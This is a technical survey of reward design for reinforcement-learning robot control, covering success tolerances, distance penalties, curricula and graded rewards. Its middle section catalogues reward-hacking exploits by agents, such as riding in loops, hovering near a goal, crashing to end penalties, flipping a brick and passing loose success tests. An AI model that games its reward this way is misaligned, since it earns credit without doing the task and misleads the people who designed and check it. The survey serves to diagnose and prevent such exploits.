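Random disturbances also make behaviour vary. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that an optimal controller corrects the resulting deviations only when they interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort and can add noise, because stronger muscle commands are less precise.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x until the end of the task. Todorov and Jordan consider systems in which the control signal u has a linear effect on the state, its effort cost is quadratic and its noise grows in proportion to its size. The best control signal is then

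u = −Z⁻¹Bᵀ∇v(x).

Here ∇v is the slope of v, B describes how the controls move the state, and Z combines the penalties for effort and added noise. If v is flat in some direction, the controller does not correct deviations in that direction.

For example, suppose two hands must meet but can do so anywhere. If both drift 3 cm to the right, they can still meet, so neither needs correcting. A controller that aims each hand at a fixed point would move both back, for a total squared movement of 3² + 3² = 18 cm². If only one hand drifts 3 cm, each hand can move 1.5 cm to close the gap, for a total squared movement of 4.5 cm². Returning that hand to its fixed point would take 9 cm².

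Todorov and Jordan simulated such a task with noise. The two hands always stopped close together, but their meeting place varied considerably. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at the targets, and making one of them smaller reduced the variation there.

They also show the effect of adding penalties that the task does not need, such as one for every deviation from a planned path. As these penalties gain weight relative to the original task cost, the best controller for the combined objective does worse on the original task. If a task only requires ending inside a region, a penalty for every millimetre from the centre is one of these unnecessary penalties.

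This argument supports leaving a rest zone inside the region, but it applies to controllers that are already optimal. A learning agent may need the distance penalty to find the region. If a robot's motor noise does not grow with the size of the command, only the effort argument still applies.

### Evidence from human reaching

Liu and Todorov (2007), in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, asked people to reach over an obstacle and touch a target held by a robot. Vertical and sideways errors varied equally when the target was a bull's-eye, but vertical errors varied more when it was a vertical stripe, and people did not fully adjust to the stripe's vertical movement. However, the stripe moved downwards during the reach and the bull's-eye did not, so target shape may not explain the whole difference.

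The same experiments support the argument about unnecessary requirements. On some trials, the target jumped 9 cm sideways late in the reach, and people ended short of its new position. They came closer when they could hit the target hard, without having to stop, than when they had to touch it gently.

*Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues, 2018) came closest to varying tolerance alone. Nine people reached for a target that was either 1 cm or more than 30 cm wide, and the width changed randomly between trials. In some trials, vibration on an upper-arm muscle gave them a false sense of where their arm was. A robotic handle kept the hand on a straight path and measured how hard they pushed sideways to correct the apparent error. They pushed less when the target was wide. The difference appeared after about 100 ms, which suggests it was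 not deliberate. But people saw their sideways error after a reach only when the target was narrow, so the feedback changed along with the width.

Two other studies found similar effects. *Parallel Specification of Visuomotor Feedback Gains during Bimanual Reaching to Independent Goals* found stronger corrections for narrow targets when people reached with both hands. In *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online*, the target sometimes shrank from 30 cm to 2.5 cm during the reach, and when it did, a push moved people's hands less far to the side.

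Reaches can end in similar places even when people control the hand differently. In *Control strategy of hand movement depends on target redundancy*, Togo, Yoshioka and Imamizu (2017) had ten people reach for a long bar and then for a smaller target, its length matched to the spread of each person's stopping points on the bar. The spread was about the same for both targets, but the hand resisted small pushes along the bar's length less when people reached for the bar. Togo and colleagues cite one earlier study that found no such change.

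Variety in stopping places does not prove that people correct selectively. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* shows that a model can reproduce the pattern without sensory feedback, by tensing opposing muscles in advance to stiffen the arm.

### Success states that lead nowhere

Uniform behaviour is easier to predict and test. Uniformity also matters when the agent has another task after reaching the goal, because some ways of arriving may make that task impossible.

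In *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*, Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2022) studied this problem with an agent that learns from a single demonstration. Their method turns the demonstration into a series of goals, each of which describes only part of the state. A success state is valid if the agent can go on to the next goal from there.

One task is a maze for a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its goals specify a position but not a heading. A car that reaches a goal facing a wall may crash before it can turn, but an ordinary success-region reward still gives it the maximum score for arriving.

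To fix this, they add the expected value of pursuing the next goal to the reward for reaching the current one. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* describes a later version of the method, which gets the same effect by letting the episode continue after each goal. Suppose one more goal remains and γ = 0.9. Arriving at the current goal with a heading from which the car needs five more steps to reach the next is worth 1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.59, while arriving in a state from which it can't reach the next goal is worth 1.

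Chenu and colleagues tested four versions of the original method in the maze, with 30 runs each. Both versions with the added value did better than both versions without it. Only the full method completed the maze in every run. During training, the full method also had the car continue towards the next goal from wherever it had arrived, so the car learned to recover from some states that had previously been invalid. Whether a state is valid therefore depends partly on the agent's skill, though a car that is too close to a wall to turn cannot recover however much it trains.

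The later version learned faster than a variant that treated every success state as equally good, both in the maze and on a task where a robot arm had to grasp an object and put it on a shelf. In the grasping task, the arm could reach the right position at an angle or speed that made grasping impossible.

An agent can avoid dead ends without copying the demonstration exactly. In another test, the later version trained Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, to move its pelvis through 19 positions over 15 m. The pelvis followed the demonstrated path closely, but the feet moved very differently.

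This is consistent with the minimal intervention principle, because v(x) includes all future costs. A car's heading at the mark matters if the car must then drive through a gap, but not if the task ends there. Two states inside the same success region can therefore differ greatly in v.

To solve the problem in the maze, the designer has to include the car's heading in the goal or make the reward depend on what comes next. Neither a smaller tolerance nor a distance reward based only on position would be enough, because a car exactly on its mark can still face a wall.

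## How can each reward be earned without doing the task?

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing the task the designer intended. A stuck agent also fails the task, but it earns less reward than a better policy would. More exploration or longer training may help a stuck agent, but a hack usually persists until the designer changes the reward.

A robot may stay at a wall because the reward favours staying or because the robot has failed to explore. The robot at the long wall is 1 m from its goal and needs 50 steps of 10 cm each to go around. If the penalty at each step is the distance to the goal in metres, going around adds up to a penalty of about 73, while staying adds 1 per step. In a 60-step episode, staying scores higher, so the reward is at fault. In a 100-step episode, going around scores higher, so a robot that stays has failed to explore.

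Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend taking an episode with undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the undesirable episode has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. They also object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

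By this test, some failures that look like hacks probably aren't. For example, some grippers in Shahriar and colleagues' experiments hovered near the object, but others earned the success bonus under the same reward, so training had probably not found the better policy for the ones that hovered.

### Loops, hovering and crashes

The table shows three distance-based rewards that an agent can exploit. Distances are in metres, there is no discounting, and the success region is smaller than 5 cm.

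| Reward | Exploit | Return from the exploit | Return from doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of progress, no penalty for retreat | Move 1 m back and forth 50 times | 50 | 10, from 10 m away |
| 1 − d per step; success earns 10 and ends the episode | Hover 5 cm from the goal for 50 steps | 47.5 | 10, by entering at once |
| −d per step; a crash costs 10 and ends the episode | Crash at once, 5 m from the goal | −10 | About −50, for a 20-step drive |

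In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 m around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

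A presentation of the paper by Ng and colleagues reduces the problem to a short row of states. The agent receives −1 for every step, an extra 3 for each step towards the goal, and 100 for reaching it. A step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent does best by repeating this cycle forever instead of reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward step changes the cycle's total to −2.

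This fix makes the progress term symmetric, so gains and losses cancel over any loop, as they do in potential-based shaping. Standing still also earns zero progress, so another term, such as the penalty of 1 per step, has to give the agent a reason to move.

Wang and colleagues' progress reward for a climbing humanoid also prevents an agent from earning reward by moving in loops, but it doesn't penalize the agent for creeping forward.

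The second exploit comes from adding 1 to the reward −d, which matters here because success ends the episode. Each step of delay earns the hovering agent another 0.95. There are several ways to fix this:

- Remove the constant. Hovering for 50 steps then costs 2.5, so entering the region is better.
- Let the episode continue after success, so that the agent can collect the full reward of 1 per step at the goal.
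- Give success a terminal value equal to what the agent could have earned by staying at the goal. With 50 steps left, this is 50. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, it is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The terminal bonus has to match the episode length. If the designer extends the episode to 200 steps but leaves the bonus at 50, hovering will again earn more reward than finishing the task.

In the third exploit, the agent ends the episode early to stop the penalties. An agent that stays 5 m away for 20 steps loses 100, and one that drives straight to the goal loses about 50, so crashing, with a penalty of 10, is the best option. The minimum-time reward has the same weakness, because an agent loses 20 over 20 steps, which is still worse than crashing. To remove the incentive, the designer can subtract the penalties a crashed agent would have received by staying where it was for the remaining steps, plus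 a crash penalty whose size the designer still has to choose.

### How many crashes does a reward accept?

Knox and colleagues examined this question for published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

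A reward can pass this test and still favour driving when crashes are far too frequent. Suppose a 1 km trip earns 1 for every 100 m and a crash subtracts 10. A complete trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked earns 0. Staying parked scores higher than a certain crash, but driving scores just as well as staying parked when two of every three trips crash halfway, which is one crash per kilometre. To make driving worthwhile only when crashes are at least 1,000 km apart, the penalty would have to be about 10,000.

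Knox and colleagues used the same method and found that all nine rewards allowed a car to crash more often than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply. The calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The results show what the rewards favour, not how the trained cars drove, and many of the rewards included terms other than progress.

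A very large crash penalty can teach an untrained car not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Early in training, the penalty is too small to discourage frequent crashes, which are tolerable in a simulator but not on a road.

The racing project's reward had a milder loophole. Its distance term encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the track, which usually goes with good driving but was not the aim. The designers reported that this was partly why the car failed to take the best racing line.

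### Measuring the wrong quantity

Both kinds of reward depend on the map φ from states to goals. If φ extracts the wrong quantity from the state, an agent can earn either reward without doing the task.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward for stacking alone did not work, because the arm almost never stacked the bricks by chance. They therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, and while designing these they ran into three unexpected failures:

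- **Flipping the brick.** The grasp reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, so the agent could earn it by turning the brick over. A point near one face, for example, can rise when the brick turns, even if nobody lifts it.
- **Holding the brick.** The agent didn't stack the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasp reward before it received the stacking reward.
- **Gripping it badly.** The agent earned the rewards for reaching and grasping with a grip that was unsuitable for stacking.

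In the flipped-brick example, the grasp reward that Popov and colleagues describe is a success-region reward, not a distance reward. It gives 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table. A distance reward based on the same reference point would have been just as easy to exploit.

Holding the brick may have been failed exploration rather than a hack. In the published version, a stacked brick earns 1 per step. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25, while stacking it earns 95 if the agent first goes 5 steps without reward. The agent must cross that unrewarded gap by chance before it can learn that stacking earns more. The reward weights may have been different when the failure occurred, in which case holding could have been the better policy.

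Popov and colleagues also avoided intermediate rewards by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts, so that some began with the brick nearly stacked. The stacking reward alone was then enough, so there was no grasp reward to exploit. The successful attempts must come from a human demonstrator or an already trained policy.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching a commanded speed, using a bell-shaped function of the speed error. When commanded to stand still, the robot crept forward. At 0.2 m/s, which would carry it 4 m in 20 seconds, it still earned 85% of the maximum reward.

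The bell curve is flat at its top, just as squared distance is at the goal. At low enough speeds, the lost reward is therefore smaller than any benefit that grows in proportion to speed, such as easier balance. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed whenever the command was zero, which reduced the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s. The robot could still drift if the benefit of moving rose faster than the penalty.

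The same robot also exploited a missing penalty. For rough terrain, Bora had removed the penalty on turning the waist, and the robot then kept its waist at the 45° limit on every step. The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem. The robot earned a reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and fell in 2.8% of cases instead of 5.3%. The rewards come from different reward functions, so they are only roughly comparable. In the final version, the robot receives a target waist angle and earns reward for matching it. All of these results come from simulation and a single training seed.

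### Passing the success test without succeeding

An agent can earn a success-region reward without doing the task if the test for success is too loose. Suppose a gripper must stop inside a region 10 cm wide, but the test counts any single step inside the region as a success. A gripper moving at 2 m/s crosses the region in 0.05 seconds and registers two or three successful steps without stopping.

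A speed limit inside the region rules out this fast pass, but an arm that swings back and forth can still meet the limit by turning around inside the region, because it is momentarily at rest when it turns. A dwell condition requires the agent to stay inside for some time, but if that time is half a second, the gripper can still drift across at up to 20 cm/s. Requiring a low speed for the whole half second prevents both, but it also makes chance successes rarer. The agent should also be able to observe how long it has been inside, because otherwise identical observations can lead to different rewards.

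Such conditions do not control what the agent does after the test ends. An agent may hold still for half a second and then fall, as the quadruped that lunged at its target would have done on real hardware. The dwell time must be long enough to rule out poses the agent cannot sustain.

Resting on the edge of the region is a hack only if the tolerance is wider than the task allows. Sensor noise can make the region effectively wider than the designer intended. Suppose ε is 5 cm and each distance reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A gripper resting 6 cm from the mark, like policy A, has about a 2% chance at each step of being read as inside the region. If one such reading counts as success, the gripper succeeds in about 68% of 50-step episodes. If success requires two in a row, the rate falls to about 2.5%.

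A dwell condition does not help with errors that persist. With an overhead camera, a gripper held above an object may appear to touch it the whole time. A trained classifier can also misjudge the same unusual pose every time. The noise experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that such false successes harm learning more than missed successes do. A second sensor, such as a contact-force sensor, can catch some of these errors if the same pose doesn't cause both sensors to be wrong.

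Bora's humanoid shows how a faulty success test can mislead a designer. The robot had to lift one leg, and a measure of foot height reached 61–69% of its target during training. Without exploration noise, the policy did not lift the foot. The noise moved the ankle target by about 40°, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass, but the foot still carried about 360 N, roughly half the robot's weight. Bora's remedy is to test the policy without noise and to count foot height only when the foot carries less than 1 N.

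The leg lift was made harder when the robot passed a second test, which required an average tracking error below 0.25 radians over ten joints and the whole motion. The average was 0.06–0.07 radians, although the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians. If one of ten joints misses by e for a fraction ρ of the motion, it adds only ρe/10 to the average. With ρ = 0.3, the hip's error adds 0.03 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, which also protected it from falling, and it passed the test all seven times.

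Neither measure was part of the reward, but a success-region reward based on either would have rewarded the same failures. Bora recommends measuring the largest error among the joints that should move and checking that the foot has left the ground. The foot check can be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the reference motion at half size, it was in the air for only about 30%. Running the reference motion through the check first would reveal this.

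The leg lift had another problem that no reward could fix. In the reference pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so the robot could not balance. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, but none produced a real leg lift. After Bora tilted the supporting leg by 20° in the reference motion, simply playing that motion back kept the other foot off the ground throughout. A designer should therefore check that the task is possible before blaming the reward or exploration.

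### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers often look for exploits by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 people with experience or advanced training in the field to design a reward for a small grid world and choose the algorithm and its settings.

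In this task, food and water are in different corners, and the agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task properly in every layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half worked when food and water were in opposite corners.

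One participant chose these rewards per step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 on most steps there and risks a penalty if it leaves for the food. In the smaller of the two grids, the longest walk to the food takes nine steps, and the agent has a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% chance of completing it without becoming thirsty.

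The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, as 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. Designers can make the same mistake with the reward 1 − d. A position 5 cm from the goal seems nearly as good as success, so it earns 0.95 per step, and 50 steps there earn more than the success bonus.

Booth and colleagues also found that people tend to tune a reward to one algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The comparison didn't use the participants' own algorithm settings, so it doesn't prove that they chose badly.

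A reward that works in one set-up may fail in another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

In these experiments, 97% of participants added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true, sparse reward. This suggests that designers add guidance even when they don't need it. The experiments used a single grid world and no distance rewards, so they don't show which of the two rewards people get wrong more often.

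Trial and error catches some exploits. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the self-driving agents, and suggest that designers had already tuned them away. Subtle exploits are harder to see, especially if the designer judges success by the same reward used to train the agent. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both returns. If the shaped return rises while the true return does not, the agent may be exploiting the shaping. Comparing the returns cannot reveal an error in the true reward, such as the wrong reference point on a brick.

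### Is either reward safer?

Neither reward is safer in general. The three exploits in the table at the start of this section come from one-sided progress terms, added constants and early endings. A plain distance reward in fixed-length episodes avoids all three, because retreating lowers the reward as much as advancing raises it, and the agent cannot escape the penalties by ending the episode. This reward can still favour a policy that never succeeds, as it does with policy A.

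In fixed-length episodes, a 0/1 success-region reward gives the agent nothing for moving in loops or hovering outside the region. But a state that the test wrongly counts as success earns as much as a real success, so the reward is only as reliable as the test. It is therefore the better choice when the designer can check success directly, for example by confirming that a plug carries current. A distance reward is the better choice when sensors measure position reliably, the route is clear, and being closer to the goal is better for the task.

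None of these studies trained agents on both rewards and counted the exploits, so this judgement rests on calculations and individual cases. Finding no exploits with one agent is also weak evidence that a reward is safe, because exploiting a loophole that a weak agent never finds may be the best policy a stronger one learns. Bora cites earlier work showing that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour.

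## How large should the success region be, and how sharp its edge?

The task sets an upper limit on the tolerance. If a plug fits its socket only when it is within 2 mm, a wider success region rewards failures. Errors in sensing and movement set a lower limit. Training may raise that lower limit, because an untrained agent rarely enters a small region by chance.

### What limits the tolerance

The tolerance often has to be stricter than the task requires. Suppose a gripper must end within 5 cm of a mark, and the camera that reports its position has a calibration error of 1 cm. A gripper that appears to be 4.5 cm away may really be 5.5 cm away, so the tolerance on the measured distance should be at most 4 cm.

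A wide region can also make some goals trivial. If an arm must push a box to targets spread evenly over a disc of radius 15 cm around the box, a 5 cm tolerance means the box starts inside the success region for one target in nine.

Random errors limit how small the region can usefully be. Suppose the gripper always aims exactly at the mark, but its final position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 mm in each of three directions. It ends within 5 mm of the mark in only 20% of attempts, within 10 mm in 74% and within 15 mm in 97%. At a tolerance of 5 mm, a low success rate would be weak evidence of a bad policy, and the reward would depend largely on luck.

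Chance successes become rare much faster than the tolerance shrinks. In a three-dimensional goal space, the success region is a ball whose volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so halving the radius cuts the volume eightfold, and going from 5 cm to 1 cm cuts it 125-fold. If an untrained agent's positions are spread roughly evenly around the goal, the number of steps it spends inside the region falls by the same factor. An agent that spends 80 of 20,000 steps inside a 5 cm region would spend about 10 inside a 2.5 cm region and probably none inside a 1 cm one.

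As the radius ε shrinks, the number of separate visits falls more slowly if the agent moves in small steps. The number of times a path hits a ball is roughly proportional to the ball's cross-section, πε², so halving the radius cuts hits to about a quarter. The number of visits matters more when episodes end on success, as in the goal-hit rule of Vasan and colleagues.

Extra goal dimensions make the problem worse. If a robot must match three coordinates and three angles, halving all six tolerances makes the region about 64 times smaller. A designer can measure the effect before training by running the untrained agent once, without ending episodes on success, and counting how often it comes within each candidate tolerance.

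### Why the agent should aim inside the edge

A gripper that stops as soon as it enters the success region saves effort, but a small error can leave it outside. Suppose the gripper slides along a line towards the mark, the tolerance is 5 cm, and its stopping point has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

| Distance from the mark that the gripper aims for | Chance of stopping inside the region |
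|---|---|
| 5 cm | 50% |
| 4 cm | 84% |
| 3 cm | 97.7% |
| 2 cm | 99.9% |

A success-region reward can teach the agent to leave this margin if the noise is present during training. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per centimetre moved, the best aim is 2.7 cm inside the edge. Aiming further in adds more to the penalty than to the expected reward for success.

In a simulator without noise, the same agent would learn to stop at the edge, and on the real robot it would fail half the time. To prevent this, the designer can add realistic noise to the simulator or train with a smaller region. An agent trained without noise at a tolerance of 3 cm would stop 3 cm from the mark and succeed 97.7% of the time at the task's real tolerance of 5 cm. A margin also helps an agent that must stay in the region, because a gripper that returns only to the edge soon drifts out again.

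### Graded edges

A graded edge makes the reward fall gradually with distance from the region, so the agent can tell when it is getting closer.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated benchmark tasks, builds such rewards with a function called `tolerance`. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes its main settings. The bounds define the interval in which the reward is 1. The margin sets how far the slope extends beyond the bounds, and a third setting gives the reward at the end of the margin. With a margin of zero, the function is the ordinary 0/1 region reward.

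ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* contains a version of this function adapted for another robot simulator. By default, the slope is half of a bell curve (a Gaussian) that falls to 0.1 at the end of the margin. For a margin m, the reward outside the region is therefore

0.1^((d − ε)²/m²).

The table compares this reward with the flat-bottomed penalty −max(0, d − ε), with ε = 5 cm and distances in centimetres.

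| Reward | 4 cm | 6 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tolerance`, no margin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `tolerance`, Gaussian, margin 10 cm | 1 | 0.977 | 0.006 |
| `tolerance`, Gaussian, margin 50 cm | 1 | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| `tolerance`, linear, margin 10 cm | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| −max(0, d − ε) | 0 | −1 | −15 |

The Gaussian edge with a 10 cm margin is almost flat at 20 cm, so it gives little guidance there, unlike the flat-bottomed penalty. A wider margin extends the guidance but reduces the difference in reward between positions just outside the success region and those just inside it.

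A graded edge can therefore again rank policy A, which stays just outside the region, above policy B, which succeeds after a detour. With a Gaussian edge and a 10 cm margin, A scores 48.9 over 50 steps and B scores 40. B ranks higher only if the margin is below about 3.2 cm or the episode is longer than 439 steps. Over the Control Suite's 1,000-step episodes, B would score 990 and A 977.

A jump in reward at the edge of the success region makes success worth more without removing the guidance outside it. ManiSkill's code contains such a jump, probably by accident. Its "hyperbolic" option gives a reward of 0.5 just outside the bounds and 0.048 at the end of the margin, instead of the specified 0.1. With this option and a 10 cm margin, A scores 21 and B scores 40.

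The designer can also round the corner of the flat-bottomed penalty. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, provides a penalty function with a parameter that leaves the corner sharp at zero and, at any positive value, rounds it and makes the penalty positive everywhere. With bounds 5 cm either side of the mark, a slope of about 1 outside them and a rounding parameter of 0.5 cm, the penalty is 0.10 at the mark, 0.23 at 4 cm and 0.52 at the edge. This gives the agent a mild incentive to leave a safety margin, but it also makes the target a single point again, because the penalty is lowest only at the mark.

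### Graded edges for plasma and drones

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used graded edges to control a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They set a "good" and a "bad" value for each error. The reward is 1 if the error is at or below the good value, and falls quickly towards 0 beyond the bad one. They use these values to adjust precision, and found they could adapt a trained agent by continuing its training with an updated reward. Together with other changes to the agent and its training, their reward design improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation.

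*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a similar function with a good value of 0 cm and a bad value of 8 cm. The reward is 1 only at zero error, 0.82 at 1 cm, 0.37 at 4 cm and 0.1 at 8 cm. Although it has two thresholds, this is a dense reward with a point target. Its slope is steepest at the target, so the reward falls by 0.18 in the first centimetre of error, compared with only 0.02 in the first centimetre outside the success region for the Gaussian edge in the table. Training episodes ended when the error exceeded 16 cm.

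A plasma has to meet several targets at once, including the shape of its boundary and the position of its centre. Both tokamak studies combine the rewards for these targets using an average that weights the lowest ones much more heavily, so the agent cannot make up for missing one target by doing well on another. If one reward is 1 and another is 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.55, while this one gives 0.11 at the DIII-D study's setting.

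The drone study described earlier, *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, combines a wide and a narrow bell curve instead of using a region. For horizontal distance d in metres, the baseline policy's position reward is proportional to

0.6 exp(−0.5d²) + 0.4 exp(−20d²).

At 1 m from the target, the wide curve contributes 0.36 and the narrow one practically nothing. At 5 cm, the wide curve alone loses only 0.1% of its maximum, but the sum loses 2%. For a slower and more precise "inspection" policy, the study changed the coefficients from 0.5 and 20 to 4 and 150, which raises the sum's loss at 5 cm to 13%.

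Both policies, and a third designed for faster flight, had steady-state errors within about 2% over 100 simulated trials each, or about 2 cm for the target height of 1 m. The combination can therefore work, but the study doesn't show how much the second curve adds, because it did not train a policy with only one curve and it changed speed limits and other reward terms between policies.

### Tightening the tolerance during training

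A tolerance curriculum starts with a wide region, which is easy to hit, and shrinks it or mixes in smaller ones. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the two-jointed *Reacher* arm with DDPG and the −1/0 reward. They compared three ways of choosing the tolerance for each training episode:

- always 0.02
- 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05 at random
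- one of the same four values, favouring those at which the agent's success rate was changing fastest.

In the last two versions, the networks received the tolerance as an input. Without it, the same state would count as a success in one episode and a failure in another, and nothing in the agent's input would account for the difference.

Over 10 runs, agents trained with random tolerances performed better at a tolerance of 0.02 than agents trained only at 0.02, and their performance varied less between runs, even though only about a quarter of their training episodes used that strict tolerance. Fournier and colleagues suggest that the agent generalised from successes at loose tolerances to stricter ones. A movement that meets a strict tolerance also meets every looser one, so the tasks are closely related.

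The adaptive version learned faster at first and ended with higher accuracy than random sampling. Every 1,000 steps, it tested the agent on 10 targets at each tolerance and compared the average of the last three scores with the average of the three before. It then chose each tolerance with a probability proportional to the fourth power of the change. A drop in success also counted as a change, so the agent returned to tolerances at which it was getting worse. The agent mostly practised loose tolerances for about 150,000 steps and strict ones after that.

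These tests are expensive. At 50 steps per test episode, they take up to 2,000 steps for every 1,000 steps of training. Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, avoided them by using a fixed schedule:

ε = ε_end + (1 − k/s)^α (ε_start − ε_end).

Here k is the current training epoch, s is the number of epochs over which the tolerance shrinks, and α sets the shape of the schedule. They used α = 0.8, which shrinks the tolerance a little more slowly at first than a linear schedule would. The networks again received the tolerance as an input.

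A UR5e arm was trained to reach a given position and orientation. The sparse reward was 1 for success and −0.02 for every other step, while the dense reward replaced the −0.02 with a distance penalty. Episodes ended on success. The tolerance was the same number in metres and in radians, so 0.25 meant 25 cm and about 14°.

| | Fixed tolerance | Shrinking tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, success in simulation | 0% | 71.5% |
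| Sparse reward, success on the real arm | 0% | 70.5% |
| Sparse reward, training time | 52.5 hours | 19.7 hours |
| Dense reward, success in simulation | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| Dense reward, success on the real arm | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Dense reward, training time | 22.5 hours | 18.0 hours |

The curriculum made the sparse reward usable, but the dense reward did better even with a fixed tolerance. With the sparse reward, Luo and colleagues had to start the tolerance at 0.25 for the agent to learn anything, compared with 0.15 for the dense reward. They also shrank it more slowly, over 2,500 epochs instead of 1,000, because sparse-reward learning was sensitive to changes in tolerance. This left only 500 of the 3,000 training epochs at the final tolerance, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

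A single schedule for all goals can fail when some goals are harder than others. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had to reach points on a plane with walls, many of them unreachable. Each training task had a goal position and a tolerance, and the final aim was to reach as many positions as possible at the smallest tolerance, 0.05.

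They compared two methods, GRADIENT and CURROT, over 20 runs. GRADIENT followed a predetermined path from easy to hard tasks, here by steadily lowering the maximum tolerance. As the tolerance fell, more goals became impossible to reach, and the agent wasted practice on them. CURROT made tasks harder only while the agent's predicted performance stayed high enough. It began with goals near the start and kept wider tolerances for goals inside walls, which the agent could approach but never reach.

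CURROT had a clearly higher success rate on the reachable goals than GRADIENT and the other curriculum methods. Only an agent trained on reachable goals alone did better. Several of the other methods kept training the agent at wide tolerances until late in training, which suggests that a curriculum also needs to direct training towards the final tolerance.

### Two tolerances for a mobile robot

A robot in use sometimes cannot get as close to its goal as the designer would like. Nav2's *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker*, part of an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, handles this with two tolerances. By default, it accepts a robot within 0.10 m of the goal at once. It accepts one within 0.25 m only if one of these conditions holds:

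- The robot has almost stopped, moving below 0.10 m/s and turning below 0.10 rad/s, for 15 control cycles in a row.
- Its distance to the goal has not improved for 15 cycles.
- It has passed a finish line drawn through the goal, at right angles to its first pose within 0.25 m.

In every case, the robot must also face within 0.25 radians (about 14°) of the required direction. By default, once the robot has passed the position test, the checker tests only its direction, so a small drift while the robot turns on the spot doesn't cause a failure.

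The checker also ignores the goal while more than 1 m of the planned route remains. Without this rule, a robot on the wrong side of a thin wall could pass the test because it is only 20 cm from the goal in a straight line.

These rules suit a robot whose controller already tries to reach the goal exactly, but they would make a poor training reward. Under a minimum-time reward, an agent could learn to aim only for the wider tolerance, stopping 24 cm away and waiting for 15 cycles, or crossing the finish line 20 cm to one side. A designer could train with the 0.10 m tolerance and keep the wider one for deployment.

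### How the tolerance changes a reported success rate

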